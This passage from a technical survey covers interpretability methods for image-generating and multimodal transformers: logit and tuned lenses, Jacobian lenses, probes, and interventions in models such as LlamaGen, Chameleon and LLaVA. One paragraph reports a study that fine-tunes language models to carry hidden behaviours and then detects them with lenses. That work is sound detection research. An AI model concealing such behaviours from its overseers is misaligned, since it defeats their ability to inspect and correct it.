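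The swap in the toy model is an extreme case. Over the last layers of Oskin's models, the best-fitting rotation explained only 38% of the change in the state. The state also grew to 1.74 times its original length, and a rotation cannot change length. Late layers mostly wrote the answer anew from information stored elsewhere, as in the example with the third number. If image generators work the same way, their early readings should more often be blank or noisy than systematically reversed.

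Training can force the middle layers to be readable, but this can make the model less accurate. When Oskin added a penalty for every layer whose reading differed from the final one, accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 0.271 to 0.142 at the strongest setting. A penalty on the angle alone preserved most of the accuracy, at 0.258. But with this penalty, the MLP layers contributed +9,103 to the final token's score and attention contributed −8,113, whereas the MLP total in ordinary models was +255. The attributions of such a model are almost meaningless, even though its layers are easy to read. An image generator trained for early exits could have the same problem.

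### What is different about image tokens

Lin et al. and He et al. both found that hidden states in next-token generators shift from representing the current cell to representing the next one only in the later part of the network. He et al. also found that the states resembled the current token's codebook vector more than they ever resembled the next token's, which they attribute to the current token being known while the next is still uncertain. A middle state can therefore contain a lot of information about colour and texture that need not align with the next token's output row. Masked models such as MAE-VQGAN avoid this problem because a blank cell has no current token.

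Codebook entries describe local appearance, so no entry stands for an object such as "dog" or a layout such as "horizon halfway up". A middle layer can represent "left ear of a dog" without yet specifying which of the many possible tokens will depict it. The output head can express such a state only as a slight preference spread over hundreds of tokens.

**Similar tokens.** Probability also spreads across tokens when a layer's state represents dark fur but doesn't yet favour one of several near-duplicate tokens for it. *LANTERN* gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them, which is similar to checking an early layer's decoded token against the last layer's. The image generator accepted 4% of the drafts. When the rule also counted the probability of up to 100 neighbouring codebook entries, acceptance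 rose to as much as 26%, and with 1,000 neighbours to 37%. Part of the increase would occur with any grouping of tokens.

*Exploiting Discriminative Codebook Prior for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) describes IAR, a method that adds a training objective for predicting the right cluster of tokens. Group scores should be more meaningful in a generator trained this way, though perhaps still only at its last layer.

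If the last layer spreads probability over many tokens, an earlier layer's distribution that looks uninformative may be close to the final one. A uniform distribution over a codebook of 16,384 entries has 14 bits of entropy. If the last layer's distribution has 9 bits and an earlier layer's has 10, the entropy has already fallen by four of the five bits at the earlier layer, even though 10 bits would look uninformative in a language model.

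**Corrections to coarser scales.** A VAR token encodes the correction still needed after the coarser scales. If a region should end up with a brightness of 0.7 and the coarser scales add up to 0.6, the next token has to add 0.1. If they add up to 0.9, it has to subtract 0.2. A middle layer that represents the intended brightness would hold the same value in both cases, but the correct tokens differ. Later layers have to compute the difference, so a lens reading taken before that point would be wrong even though the layer represents the right brightness.

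Some coarse-to-fine models use a separate codebook for each kind of token. In *Spectral Image Tokenizer* (2024), the same index can have different meanings for coarse and detail tokens, and the transformer has separate input embeddings and output layers for the two. Applying the wrong output layer would produce valid indices with the wrong meaning. In models that also handle words, text and image states may lie in different regions of the residual stream.

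### Object classes in the middle of LlamaGen

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understand Before You Generate*, tested whether LlamaGen's middle layers contain information about whole objects. They used the smallest version, LlamaGen-B, which generates a 256 × 256 image as 256 tokens. At eight evenly spaced steps in the sequence, they took the state after the sixth of the 12 layers, and they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the image's ImageNet class. The model normally receives the class label at the start, which would have given the answer away, so they replaced it with the empty label from the unprompted run.

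The probe named the correct class for 21% of images, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Accuracy was very low at the first steps, rose as more of the picture became visible, and fell again after step 192. These class-label results show that a state halfway through the network can contain information about the object that no single image token could express. The study did not decode the states into image tokens.

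Yue and colleagues interpret the late drop as a loss of information about the object, but the later states may simply not need to include the object's class, because attention can still retrieve it from earlier positions. With 16 tokens per row, step 192 is the end of row 12 of 16, and the last four rows often show ground or background. The probe was applied to one position at a time, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. Attention maps offer some support for the researchers' view, since most of the weight went to neighbouring cells and to the first position, where the label normally sits.

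The researchers then added training objectives that rewarded similar states across different steps and across slightly altered versions of the same image. The altered versions are useful because even a small change to an image can give it completely different tokens. Probe accuracy rose to 55%, and FID without guidance fell from 26.26 to 18.44. Object information and image quality improved together, but the new objectives changed the whole model, so the improvement doesn't prove that ordinary LlamaGen uses the class information that the probe detected.

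The depth at which such objectives work best might seem to reveal where a generator represents objects, but the results disagree:

- Yue and colleagues got the best images by attaching their objectives to layer 6 of 12, and the worst by attaching them to the last layer.
- Lin and colleagues, who trained LlamaGen to match the features of an image-recognition network, had most success at layer 8.
- *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports the best results at layer 1, and argues that this leaves the deeper layers free to work on fine detail.

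These experiments show where an extra objective helps training. An ordinary model may keep the same information somewhere else.

### The generator and the tokenizer

Even when a reading matches the model's final tokens, the tokenizer's decoder still has to turn them into a picture. He et al. attribute much of the weakness of token-by-token generators to a mismatch between the generator and this decoder. One source is the generator's errors, which lead to combinations of tokens that the decoder never saw in training. The other is the generator's training objective, which ignores how close a wrong token's codebook vector is to the right one.

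Their remedy, reAR, changes the generator's training in two ways. It replaces some of the earlier tokens with random ones so that the model learns to cope with errors. It also attaches two small two-layer networks to the transformer. One recovers the current token's codebook vector from the state at the input, and the other predicts the next token's vector from the state at three-quarters of the depth. In a model with 461 million parameters, FID improved from 3.02 to 1.86. The share of exactly correct tokens on unseen photographs rose only from 11.8% to 12.3%, so most of the gain must have come from something other than picking the exact token more often.

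He and colleagues also compared variants in shorter training runs of a 20-layer model, without guidance:

| Change to training | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 21.32 |
| Reuse the codebook vectors inside the transformer | 21.08 |
| Predict the next codebook vector at layer 10 | 21.29 |
| Predict the next codebook vector at layer 15 | 20.03 |
| Predict the next codebook vector at layer 20 | 20.28 |
| As at layer 15, and recover the current vector at the input | 19.72 |
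| As at layer 15, and recover the current vector at layer 5 | 21.36 |

Reusing the codebook vectors directly made little difference, which suggests that they are a poor representation for the transformer's computation. Predicting them through a small network helped most at layer 15, where an ordinary model's states are already most similar to the next token's vector. Making layer 5 preserve the current token's vector removed the gain, perhaps because the model already needs that layer's capacity to predict the next cell.

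This mismatch is separate from the one between middle layers and the output head. A state can fit the output head's rows perfectly and still produce tokens that decode into a poor image. After a suitable conversion, a state can also lie close to the right codebook vector even though the output head ranks another token first.

### Telling "absent" from "unreadable"

If a lens reading at layer 6 shows no preference between dark and light fur, either the model has not computed the choice yet, or layer 6 stores it in a form that the output head can't decode. A probe can help to distinguish these cases. The researcher trains a linear classifier on layer-6 states from the chosen cells, labelling each state by whether the final log ratio D favours dark or light. The test images must not appear in the training set, because neighbouring cells of one picture are so similar that the probe could succeed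 by relying on features specific to that picture.

The same classifier also needs a control. Barez and colleagues describe one that trains the probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the true labels. If the probe reaches 85% on the true labels and 80% on random ones, the state explains little of its success. For images, the way the researcher assigns the random labels matters. One random label per picture makes the control too easy to beat, because nothing the probe learns from the training pictures can help it with new ones. A stricter control bases the label on the current image token, giving each token a random label that stays the same across all pictures, so the probe can score well just by recognising tokens. A probe on the input embeddings is also worth running to measure how much the current token reveals before any layer has acted.

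Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes because a complex one may compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the state. *AdaDecode* (2025), a paper on speeding up language models, found that at middle layers the original output head gives mostly low probabilities to the model's eventual words, while newly trained heads often give them high ones. This is strong evidence that the states contain enough information to predict the word, but it doesn't show that the model itself had extracted the prediction by then, because each new head could be doing some of the remaining work.

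An intervention tests whether the model uses what the probe has found. Let w be the direction along which a linear probe separates dark from light. Erasing that direction from the state h gives

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

In the model with the swap, a probe on the layer-1 states would find the direction w = (−1, 1), with higher values for sky. Erasing the part of the state along w turns (0.6, 1.2) into (0.9, 0.9). Layer 2 swaps the two equal numbers, and sky and grass both end with a score of 1.8. Neither token now scores higher, so the model was using that direction to choose between them, even though the lens had shown grass. The researcher can instead replace only the part of the state along w with the same part from another run and check whether the output changes to match that run.

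Copying the whole state is less specific. A state from the black-cat run might encode only the word "black", which later layers would use to produce the fur. Patching in that state would change the picture even though no layer had yet determined which of the two groups of tokens to output. But copying the whole state is the only option if the probe finds no direction.

| Lens reading | Probe, compared with control | Intervention | Permitted conclusion |
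|---|---|---|---|
| Correct group | Better | Changes the choice | The state holds the choice in the output head's terms, and the model uses it |
| Wrong group or no preference | Better | Changes the choice | The state holds the choice and the model uses it, but the output head can't read it yet |
| Wrong group or no preference | Better | No change | The information is there, with no evidence that the model uses it |
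| Correct group | Better | No change | The choice is readable, but the model may not depend on this copy of it |
| Wrong group or no preference | No better | Changes the choice | The state matters, in a form that the probe missed or through something else in the patch |
| Wrong group or no preference | No better | No change | There is no sign of the choice at this layer and position |

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Suppose the toy model's state had another number recording whether a photograph was taken indoors, but no later layer used it. A probe could read that number perfectly, yet erasing it would not change the output. The probes Vilas and colleagues trained on image classifiers were a milder case, since their scores did not show which patches mattered for the decision.

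If erasing information from a state does not change the output, the model may still use that information, because it may hold a second copy or the erasure may have been incomplete. A linear probe can also miss a choice the model has already made. The state may encode the choice in a way no linear classifier can separate, or the choice may be stored at another position, from which attention will copy it later. Before concluding that a choice is absent from layer 6, a researcher would have to repeat the probe at the other cells and at the prompt positions.

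## Models that handle both words and image tokens

In some image generators, the output head scores words as well as image tokens, so researchers can also use the word scores to look for content that the image tokens don't reveal. No codebook entry stands for "dog", but the word "dog" might get a high score at a cell that will show part of a dog.

Chameleon has this kind of output head. According to *MoMa* (2024), which builds on Chameleon's design, 8,192 of the 65,536 entries in the vocabulary are image tokens. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains that such models train with a single loss over the whole vocabulary, so words and image tokens compete for probability at every position.

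### One state, three readings

A researcher can apply softmax to the words only, to the image tokens only, or to both together. Suppose the vocabulary has two words, "dog" and "the", and 30 near-identical image tokens for dark fur. In state A, "dog" scores 4, "the" scores 2, and every fur token scores 2. In state B, the words have the same scores as in state A, but every fur token scores −4.

| | State A | State B |
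|---|---|---|
| "dog", joint list | 19% | 87% |
| All fur tokens together, joint list | 78% | 0.9% |
| "dog", words only | 88% | 88% |
| Each fur token, image tokens only | 3.3% | 3.3% |

In state A, "dog" is the top token on the joint list, but sampling would produce an image token 78% of the time. The two restricted readings are the same for both states, even though state A will probably produce an image token showing fur and state B will probably produce a word.

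Write Z(I) for the sum of exp(logit) over all image tokens and Z(W) for the same sum over all words. The image tokens' share of the probability is

S = Z(I) / [Z(I) + Z(W)]

An image token's joint probability is its probability among image tokens only, multiplied by S, the total probability of all image tokens. Reporting S with the two restricted readings therefore preserves all the information in the joint list.

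S has to be compared with a baseline, because a group with more tokens gets a larger share of the probability even when all scores are equal. This baseline is 12.5% in Chameleon and 46% in Emu3.5, where image tokens make up nearly half of the vocabulary. An S of 46% at an early layer would therefore suggest a preference for image tokens in Chameleon but no preference in Emu3.5. No established figures show how S changes from layer to layer in either model.

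The top word decoded from a hidden state in the middle of an image may mean little because of how the model is trained. The correct next token there is always another image token, so the model learns to give words almost no probability. The training signal on a wrong token's score is proportional to that token's probability, so once words have almost none, training hardly affects how they rank against each other.

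### Patch embeddings that turn into words

LLaVA-type models take in pictures but output only words. In LLaVA-1.5, CLIP's image encoder and a small adapter network turn a picture into 576 patch embeddings for the language model. The output head has no rows for image tokens, so it can decode a hidden state only into a softmax over words. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this softmax to find the words a model associates with each patch.

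Training sets no target for the output at image positions, so there was little reason to expect this reading to work. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tried it on LLaVA-1.5 with 170 photographs of fairly large objects. For each photograph, they picked the layer where the object's class name was the top word at the most positions on the object. On average, 23.7% of the object's positions matched in that layer, which was typically around layer 26 of 33. In Qwen2-VL, a model of similar design, the figure was 6.5%.

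Choosing the best layer separately for each photograph makes these figures somewhat too high, but requiring the exact class name makes them too low. For example, positions on a patterned sweater gave fragments such as "diam", apparently for its diamond pattern. This describes the patch well but would count as a miss.

Neo and colleagues also found that LLaVA-1.5 keeps information about an object mostly at the object's location in the image. They replaced the patch embeddings at a small object's location and immediately around it, about 33 in total, with an average embedding. The model then left out 72% of the objects it had previously named in its descriptions. It left out only 2% when they replaced 40 random embeddings, and 49% when they replaced the 40 with the strongest gradient-based influence on the answer.

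The final position, where the answer begins, appears to receive this information fairly late. When the researchers blocked its attention to the object's positions and their neighbours in layers 15 to 24, accuracy on a set of 100 questions fell to 82% of its original level. Blocking this attention in all layers reduced accuracy to 67%.

The words become readable at about the same depth, but this doesn't prove that the model uses the readable part of the state. For a photograph of apples, the readings at background positions included numbers that might be a count of the apples. Ablating those positions didn't change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared in the readings.

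### Separate regions for words and images

Chameleon and Emu3 take image tokens as input and can also output them. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compares these two models, which were trained from scratch on text and images, with several that started as language models. The released versions of Emu3 were specialised for either generating or understanding images, so the researchers fine-tuned the generating version to do both.

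The researchers first measured the cosine similarity between hidden states at image and text positions on 10,000 captioned pictures. A value of 0 means the two vectors are at right angles. In Chameleon's 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions, the median stayed below 0.10 at every layer. In Emu3, it started near 0.2 and fell to 0 in the last layers, while in LLaVA-OneVision it rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. When they clustered the states, no cluster in Chameleon or Emu3 contained both image and text states, but many clusters in the late layers of LLaVA-OneVision did.

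This separation doesn't rule out word readings at Chameleon's image positions. Suppose an image state is (10, 0, 1) and a text state is (0, 10, 1), where the first two numbers mark the kind of input and the third represents "dog". Their cosine similarity is only 0.01 because they differ so much in the first two numbers, and a clustering method would separate them perfectly. But an output row that responds only to the third number would give "dog" the same score in both.

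Serra and colleagues then looked for how image content reaches the text. They gave the models pictures of animals followed by "This animal is a" and measured where the text positions attended. In both Chameleon and Emu3, a large share of the attention went to the end-of-image marker, the token right after the picture. In Chameleon-7B, the marker received 40% to 50% of the attention in layers 2 to 6.

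They also checked which states contained the animal's class, because high attention wasn't enough to identify the route. For each state, they found the 30 most similar states from other pictures and calculated the share whose pictures showed the same class. This share exceeded 0.4 at Chameleon-7B's end-of-image marker and 0.25 at Emu3's. It stayed near zero at Chameleon's last image token, although that token received 66% to 86% of the attention in the middle and final layers.

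To test the route, they blocked attention from the text to the marker. In a separate run, they blocked attention to all the image positions but left the marker open. The table gives scores for question answering, captioning on COCO (a standard collection of photographs), and the class measure just described, taken at the model's output.

| Model | Blocked | Questions | Captions | Animal class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
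| Chameleon-7B | Nothing | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Chameleon-7B | End-of-image marker | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Chameleon-7B | Image positions | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | Nothing | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Emu3 | End-of-image marker | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Emu3 | Image positions | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Nothing | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | End-of-image marker | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
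| LLaVA-OneVision | Image positions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Chameleon-7B needs only the marker to name an animal. Its captions also depend on the image positions, and Emu3's answers to questions depend more on the image positions than on the marker. The "narrow gate" in the title therefore describes Chameleon better than Emu3.

Patching gave the same result. Inserting the marker's state from a run on one animal into a run on another made the first animal more probable than the second in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, but had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision. The patch worked best from about 30% of the way through the network, presumably because the marker collects information from the picture in the first layers.

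Chameleon and Emu3 don't have to rely on the marker. After brief fine-tuning with it hidden from the text, they did almost as well as they normally did with it. Serra and colleagues suspect three causes for the bottleneck: the models output images, they learned both kinds of input from scratch, and their tokenizers capture local appearance rather than meaning. The study included only two models of this kind, so it can't separate these causes. It also covers only the route from images to words, and it used comparisons of hidden states and interventions without projecting anything onto words or image tokens.

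At Chameleon-7B's ordinary image positions, the class measure was fairly high in early layers but declined after layer 10 of 32. In LLaVA-1.5, reading out words worked best in much deeper layers. A researcher who projects Chameleon's image positions only in the late layers may therefore miss most of the information about the object. The end-of-image marker is a more promising place to look for words, since it contains the class and text usually follows it.

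### Weak readings and successful steering in Chameleon

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, decoded Chameleon's hidden states at image positions into words. They proposed that a model represents similar meanings in similar ways, whether the input is English, Chinese, code or a picture. For 1,000 captioned photographs, they added up the probabilities of the caption's nouns at every image position and compared this total with the one for nouns from an unrelated caption. The matching nouns had the higher total in both LLaVA and Chameleon.

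A stricter test used the label of the object in each patch, such as "dog" for a patch that mostly shows a dog. In LLaVA, the correct label scored far higher than a random label. In Chameleon, it did so in only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The two tests can disagree because a caption's nouns describe the whole scene. A position might slightly favour "beach" and "dog" over "kitchen" and "plate" without showing whether its own patch contains sand or fur. The models' inputs also differ. CLIP learned from pictures paired with text, and all patches exchange information in its encoder before the language model receives them. Chameleon's image tokens come from a tokenizer trained to rebuild pixels, and each position can attend only to earlier ones. At the tip of a dog's ear, near the top of the picture, Chameleon may not yet have enough information to identify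 the dog.

If the image tokens share a softmax with the words in the joint vocabulary, they may take nearly all the probability and leave tiny values for every noun. The paper doesn't specify whether they share it. Ranking the right label against other labels would avoid the problem, because the labels' order is the same with or without the image tokens.

Wu and colleagues also found that, in both models, matching captions and pictures had more similar hidden states than mismatched ones. This is compatible with the near-right angles in *The Narrow Gate*. In the example with three numbers, changing the text state from "dog" to "cat" would slightly lower an already tiny cosine similarity, and a comparison with unrelated captions measures this small difference.

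Despite the weak readings, English words could be used to change Chameleon's answers about pictures. The researchers showed it pictures with two plain colours, such as red and blue. At the positions of one colour, they replaced the hidden states from a chosen layer onwards with the output row for a new colour word minus the row for the old one. They then asked the model which two colours were in the picture. An answer counted as correct only if it named both the new colour and the untouched one, so the model couldn't be marked correct for just repeating the inserted word. At the best layer, it answered correctly in more than 80% of the 48 cases.

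So later computation in Chameleon can use word directions at image positions. This doesn't show that the model normally stores colour along those directions, because the intervention replaced the original states entirely with something much simpler. It may be like writing "green" on a photograph, where a reader understands the label even though the photograph represents its colours differently. The inserted direction may also have affected the answer through the end-of-image marker, which the intervention left unchanged.

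### Comparing states with words in context

A word's output row is the same in every sentence, but its hidden state depends on the words around it. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, used this difference to read patch embeddings and the hidden states that develop from them. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the language model on about three million picture captions and store the hidden states of the words at eight layers.
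2. Take the state at an image position, at any layer, and find the stored states with the highest cosine similarity.
3. Report the words that those states came from, with their captions.

For example, at a position showing part of a tall building, the method returned "stories" from a caption about a building with many stories. An output row couldn't distinguish this meaning from "stories" in a book.

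The researchers compared the method with the logit lens and with a search for the nearest input embedding. They tested nine models they built by training only an adapter between an existing image encoder and an existing language model, and six ready-made models. They used GPT-5 to check whether any of each method's top five words described the patch, something related to it, or something elsewhere in the picture. Averaged over all models and layers, 68% of positions passed this check with the new method, 32% with the input embeddings and 24% with the logit lens. GPT-5's ratings agreed substantially with people's on 1,020 examples.

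The gap was widest in the early layers. In the nine purpose-built models, the logit lens gave interpretable words at fewer than 25% of positions there, though the share rose to 60–80% in the late layers of some. With stored states, most positions were interpretable at every layer. Even before the first layer, the patch embeddings were often closest to word states from layers 8 to 16. The adapter had apparently learned to produce vectors that resemble the states of words already processed in context, and neither the input embeddings nor the output rows represent those states well.

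The 68% is generous because only one of the five words had to fit, and that word could describe another part of the picture. The stored words also came from descriptions of photographs, so even a poor match is more likely than a random vocabulary entry to name something visible. But this can't easily explain why the matches varied so much by layer and model with the older methods and so little with the new one. Two larger ready-made models, with 32 and 34 billion parameters, did worse, at 33% to 35%.

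Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the interpretable content affects the model's answers, and they leave models like Chameleon to future work. In those models, the large shared difference between image and text states could distort the search. Subtracting the average image state from every image state, and the average text state from every text state, would be a sensible first step. Krojer and colleagues' method also only turns image states into words, whereas *The Elephant in the Question* drew the states of words as pictures.

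### Readable evidence that doesn't reach the answer

When a model calls a red traffic light green, either its hidden states don't encode that the light is red, or they do and the model fails to use that information. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each happens. They asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, which both output only words, about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 pictures.

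One probe applies the output head to the hidden states at the object's positions and ranks the vocabulary. For a red object, it calculates the share of other colour words that rank below "red" at every layer. A simple classifier then uses these results to decide whether the hidden states contain evidence for red. Because the probe compares only colours with colours, it works even when "red" ranks far below the top of the whole vocabulary. A second probe checks whether the model has located the object.

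Among the wrong answers, the probes found evidence for the right one in 84.4% of cases in LLaVA-1.6 and 70.0% in Qwen2.5-VL. The probes can also find evidence that isn't there, so the researchers calculated a lower bound:

share with evidence ≥ 1 − P(nothing found) / P(nothing found after adding noise)

Suppose the probes detect no evidence in 15% of the wrong answers, but in 60% once noise covers part of the object's appearance. Then at most 15/60, or 25%, of the original errors lacked the evidence, and at least 75% had it. This assumes that the probes would detect nothing at least as often when the evidence is missing as they do in the noisy pictures. The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA-1.6 and 61.0% for Qwen2.5-VL.

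The researchers then increased the attention from the text to the object's positions. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of those where they hadn't. The difference supports their distinction between the two kinds of error, but about three-quarters of the errors of the first kind remained. Perhaps too little attention wasn't the cause of those errors, or the probes had extracted something that the rest of the model couldn't use.

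In models that generate images, too, a direction's importance is hard to judge from how easily it can be read or how much of the hidden states' variation it accounts for. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed the direction from the average image representation to the average word representation and removed it from hidden states while the models solved text-only problems. In Chameleon-7B, removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 percentage points but didn't harm performance on logical expressions. The direction accounted for only about 0.14% of the states' variation. In BAGEL, another model that generates images, a probe could read the corresponding direction for understanding pictures, but removing it had no selective effect on spatial tasks.

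### What a failed word reading leaves open

If the word "dog" doesn't appear at the image positions of a dog, several explanations are possible, and each has its own check.

| Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Image tokens hold nearly all the probability | Report S, and rank "dog" against other animals |
| All image states favour the same few words | Subtract the average word scores from many unrelated pictures |
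| The information has moved to another position | Read the end-of-image marker, then patch it |
| The state resembles "dog" in a sentence more than the output row for "dog" | Search stored states of words in context |
| The state describes a texture or shape with no common name | Read the image tokens, or train a probe |
| The model has not identified the dog at this position | Repeat the checks at later positions and other layers |

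A failed reading is informative when the same method succeeds in comparable cases. If the method finds "cat" at most cat positions in a model but never "dog" at dog positions, the model probably represents the two animals differently or fails to recognise dogs. If it finds no animals, the method itself may be at fault.

Even when a hidden state correctly decodes to the word "dog", that doesn't show whether the model will draw dark or light fur. A state can also strongly favour the image tokens for dark fur without decoding to a useful word, since the model may not need a word for what it is about to draw.

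## Translating a state before reading or drawing it

If a hidden state encodes a visual choice in a form that the output head can't decode, a researcher can convert the state first. In the toy model whose second layer swaps two numbers, the state after layer 1 is (0.6, 1.2), and the plain lens gives grass a higher score than sky. Swapping the numbers first gives (1.2, 0.6), and the output head then correctly gives sky the higher score.

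Nobody knows the right conversion for a real network in advance, so researchers estimate it. They can fit a map that reproduces the model's final output, or average how the later layers respond to small changes in the state. They can also skip the token scores and use an image generator to draw the state.

### Fitting a map to the final output

*Tuned lens* is the name that *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* gave in 2023 to a lens with a trained translator for each layer. The translator consists of a matrix A(l) and a constant vector b(l). The model's own normalisation and output head do the rest:

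score(l, v) = w(v) · norm(A(l) x(l) + b(l))

Training changes only A(l) and b(l), to minimise the divergence between the model's final distribution and the translated reading, averaged over many positions. The target is the model's own output rather than the correct next word, so a translator has to reproduce the model's mistakes and isn't rewarded for using information about the correct word that the model hasn't learned to use. This target would also suit image tokens, because the "correct" token in a photograph is partly arbitrary, and the model's distribution includes the probability of every near-duplicate token.

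The constant vector corrects for anything that later layers add equally to every state. Without it, the plain lens gives too much probability to some words at every position. In the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average word probabilities diverged from those of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits at most depths. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia language models, one 75 times as large as the other, differ by only 0.0068 bits. The matrix corrects for changes in direction and scale. In Pythia 12B, for example, two numbers in the hidden state vary far more than all the others starting at layer 4.

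Plain readings of BLOOM and the small model OPT 125M also tended to return the input word as the top word in more than half the layers. This kind of copying can make an early image reading look finished. Fitting a translator to the final output should remove most of it.

The tuned lens predicted text much better than the plain lens in every model family tested, and with much less bias. A translator for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with slightly worse predictions. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it.

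The size of the translation matrix depends only on the width of the hidden state, so a large codebook doesn't make it bigger. For Emu3.5, the matrix would need about 26 million numbers per layer, while a separate output head would need 671 million per layer for the image tokens alone.

The method's weakness is that a translator uses any information that predicts the output, even information the model doesn't use. Suppose again that the toy model's state has a number for "indoors" that no later layer reads. Indoor pictures rarely contain sky, so the translator would learn to lower the score for sky when that number is high. The reading would be accurate but would describe a calculation the model never performs.

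The researchers checked for this by finding the directions that most affected the tuned lens and removing them from the model's own states. This tended to have an unusually strong effect on the model's output as well, so the translators relied at least partly on information that the model uses. All of these results concern words.

### Averaging the response of the later layers

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 because they objected that the tuned lens learns correlations and tends to skip to the final answer when a question requires an unstated intermediate step. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes both the objection and the Jacobian lens.

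A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in a final hidden state changes when one number in an earlier state changes slightly. With x(l, t) for the state after layer l at position t, the lens uses

J(l) = average over prompts and positions t of [Σ ∂x(L, t′) / ∂x(l, t)], summed over all t′ ≥ t

p(l, v) = softmax over v of [w(v) · norm(J(l) x(l))]

The sum runs over later positions because attention can carry information forward from position t. If J(l) leaves every state unchanged, the formula gives the plain lens.

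In the toy model with the swap, J(1) is the swap itself, so the reading is correct. The unused number for "indoors" doesn't affect the reading because changing it doesn't affect the scores. But the method can miss a choice that the model uses. Suppose the state after layer 1 is (0, 0, 1) for sky and (0, 0, −1) for grass, and layer 2's output depends only on whether the third number is positive. Changing 1 to 1.01 makes no difference to the output, so the derivative is zero and the reading is blank. A tuned lens would get both cases right because it needs only the outcomes.

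Fitting the lens requires no training but a lot of computation. Each prompt needs one backward pass (a calculation that traces effects back through the network) for every number in the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts. Using 1,000 images would take 768,000 backward passes for the smallest LlamaGen and more than five million for Emu3.5, although software can run many of them together.

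The Jacobian can also translate the output of a single component. In the original toy model, head A writes (0.3, 0.9), and its direct attribution to sky minus grass is −1.2. If layer 2 swaps the two numbers, J(1) turns the head's output into (0.9, 0.3), which gives +1.2. The new value includes the head's effect through layer 2, which direct attribution leaves out. But in a real network, J(l) is an average over many prompts, so it can't show the head's effect on a later MLP in one particular image.

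Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, tested whether later layers of Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer language model, respond to the directions that the Jacobian lens finds. In questions about capitals, they edited the hidden state at a country's name, replacing the part along that country's direction with a part along another country's direction. At the best layer, the model then gave the second country's capital in 73% of cases. The same edit with plain output rows succeeded in 2% of cases at that layer, and a random edit of the same size never succeeded.

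The edit almost never worked for antonyms and translations, although copying the whole state from another prompt worked in at least 80% of cases. So the state contained the word, but the Jacobian lens failed to recover it. Results were worst for words with many dictionary meanings, and Zahedi and colleagues think that averaging over contexts preserves only the effects a word has consistently. Image tokens could have the same problem, since one token for a dark texture may be used for fur, hair or shadow.

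Two theoretical papers find that averaging biases what the Jacobian lens shows. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across positions. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) finds that it mostly reflects predictions for the near future. In Janus-Pro's grid, the cell to the right is one token ahead, but the cell below is 24 tokens ahead. A Jacobian lens might therefore reveal a plan for the next few cells of a row more easily than a plan for a vertical edge.

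### Filtering the average

Ayonrinde and Lindsey developed a variant called J++ that filters out some of the noise. As Petrowitsch and colleagues explain, it sorts each layer's states into eight clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines them into one matrix:

J++(l) = Σ w(l, i) J(l, i), summed over the clusters i = 1, …, 8

Ayonrinde and Lindsey fitted the weights w(l, i) on questions with a known intermediate step, such as "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?" For this question, the lens should read out "heart", which the question doesn't mention. Clusters with incoherent readings get small or negative weights.

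J++ also changes the backward pass to keep noise from building up across layers. *R-Lens making J-Lens more faithful on early layers* makes a similar change, holding the normalisation scale fixed and treating each activation function as multiplication by its current factor. The same convention makes direct attributions add up through Janus-Pro's image head.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the lenses on language models that they had fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours. They took the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights, decoded them into words, and checked how high the words for the hidden behaviour ranked. The Jacobian lens improved the median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. It also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, so the combined ranking rarely improved. J++ improved the combined ranking in all 12 settings. Results were mixed when they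 decoded differences between hidden states instead of weight changes.

It is unclear which labelled questions J++ should use in an image generator. An intermediate step such as "this is a dog" has no image token of its own, so the weights would have to come from visual decisions with known token sets, such as whether fur is dark or light.

### What a lens for image tokens would need

No published tuned lens or Jacobian lens appears to decode hidden states into image tokens. The nearest visual use is *JLD* (2026), which applies a Jacobian lens to image features to measure how different two pictures look. Although it used no human ratings, the lens reacted less to fine colour patterns than the raw features did. It was also less sensitive to fine diagonal stripes than to horizontal and vertical ones, as human vision is. But it outputs only a distance between pictures and doesn't score tokens.

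*The Elephant in the Question* fitted tuned lenses to four models that handle both text and images, and Jacobian lenses to three of them. It used 200 passages of plain text to fit the lenses, which output words.

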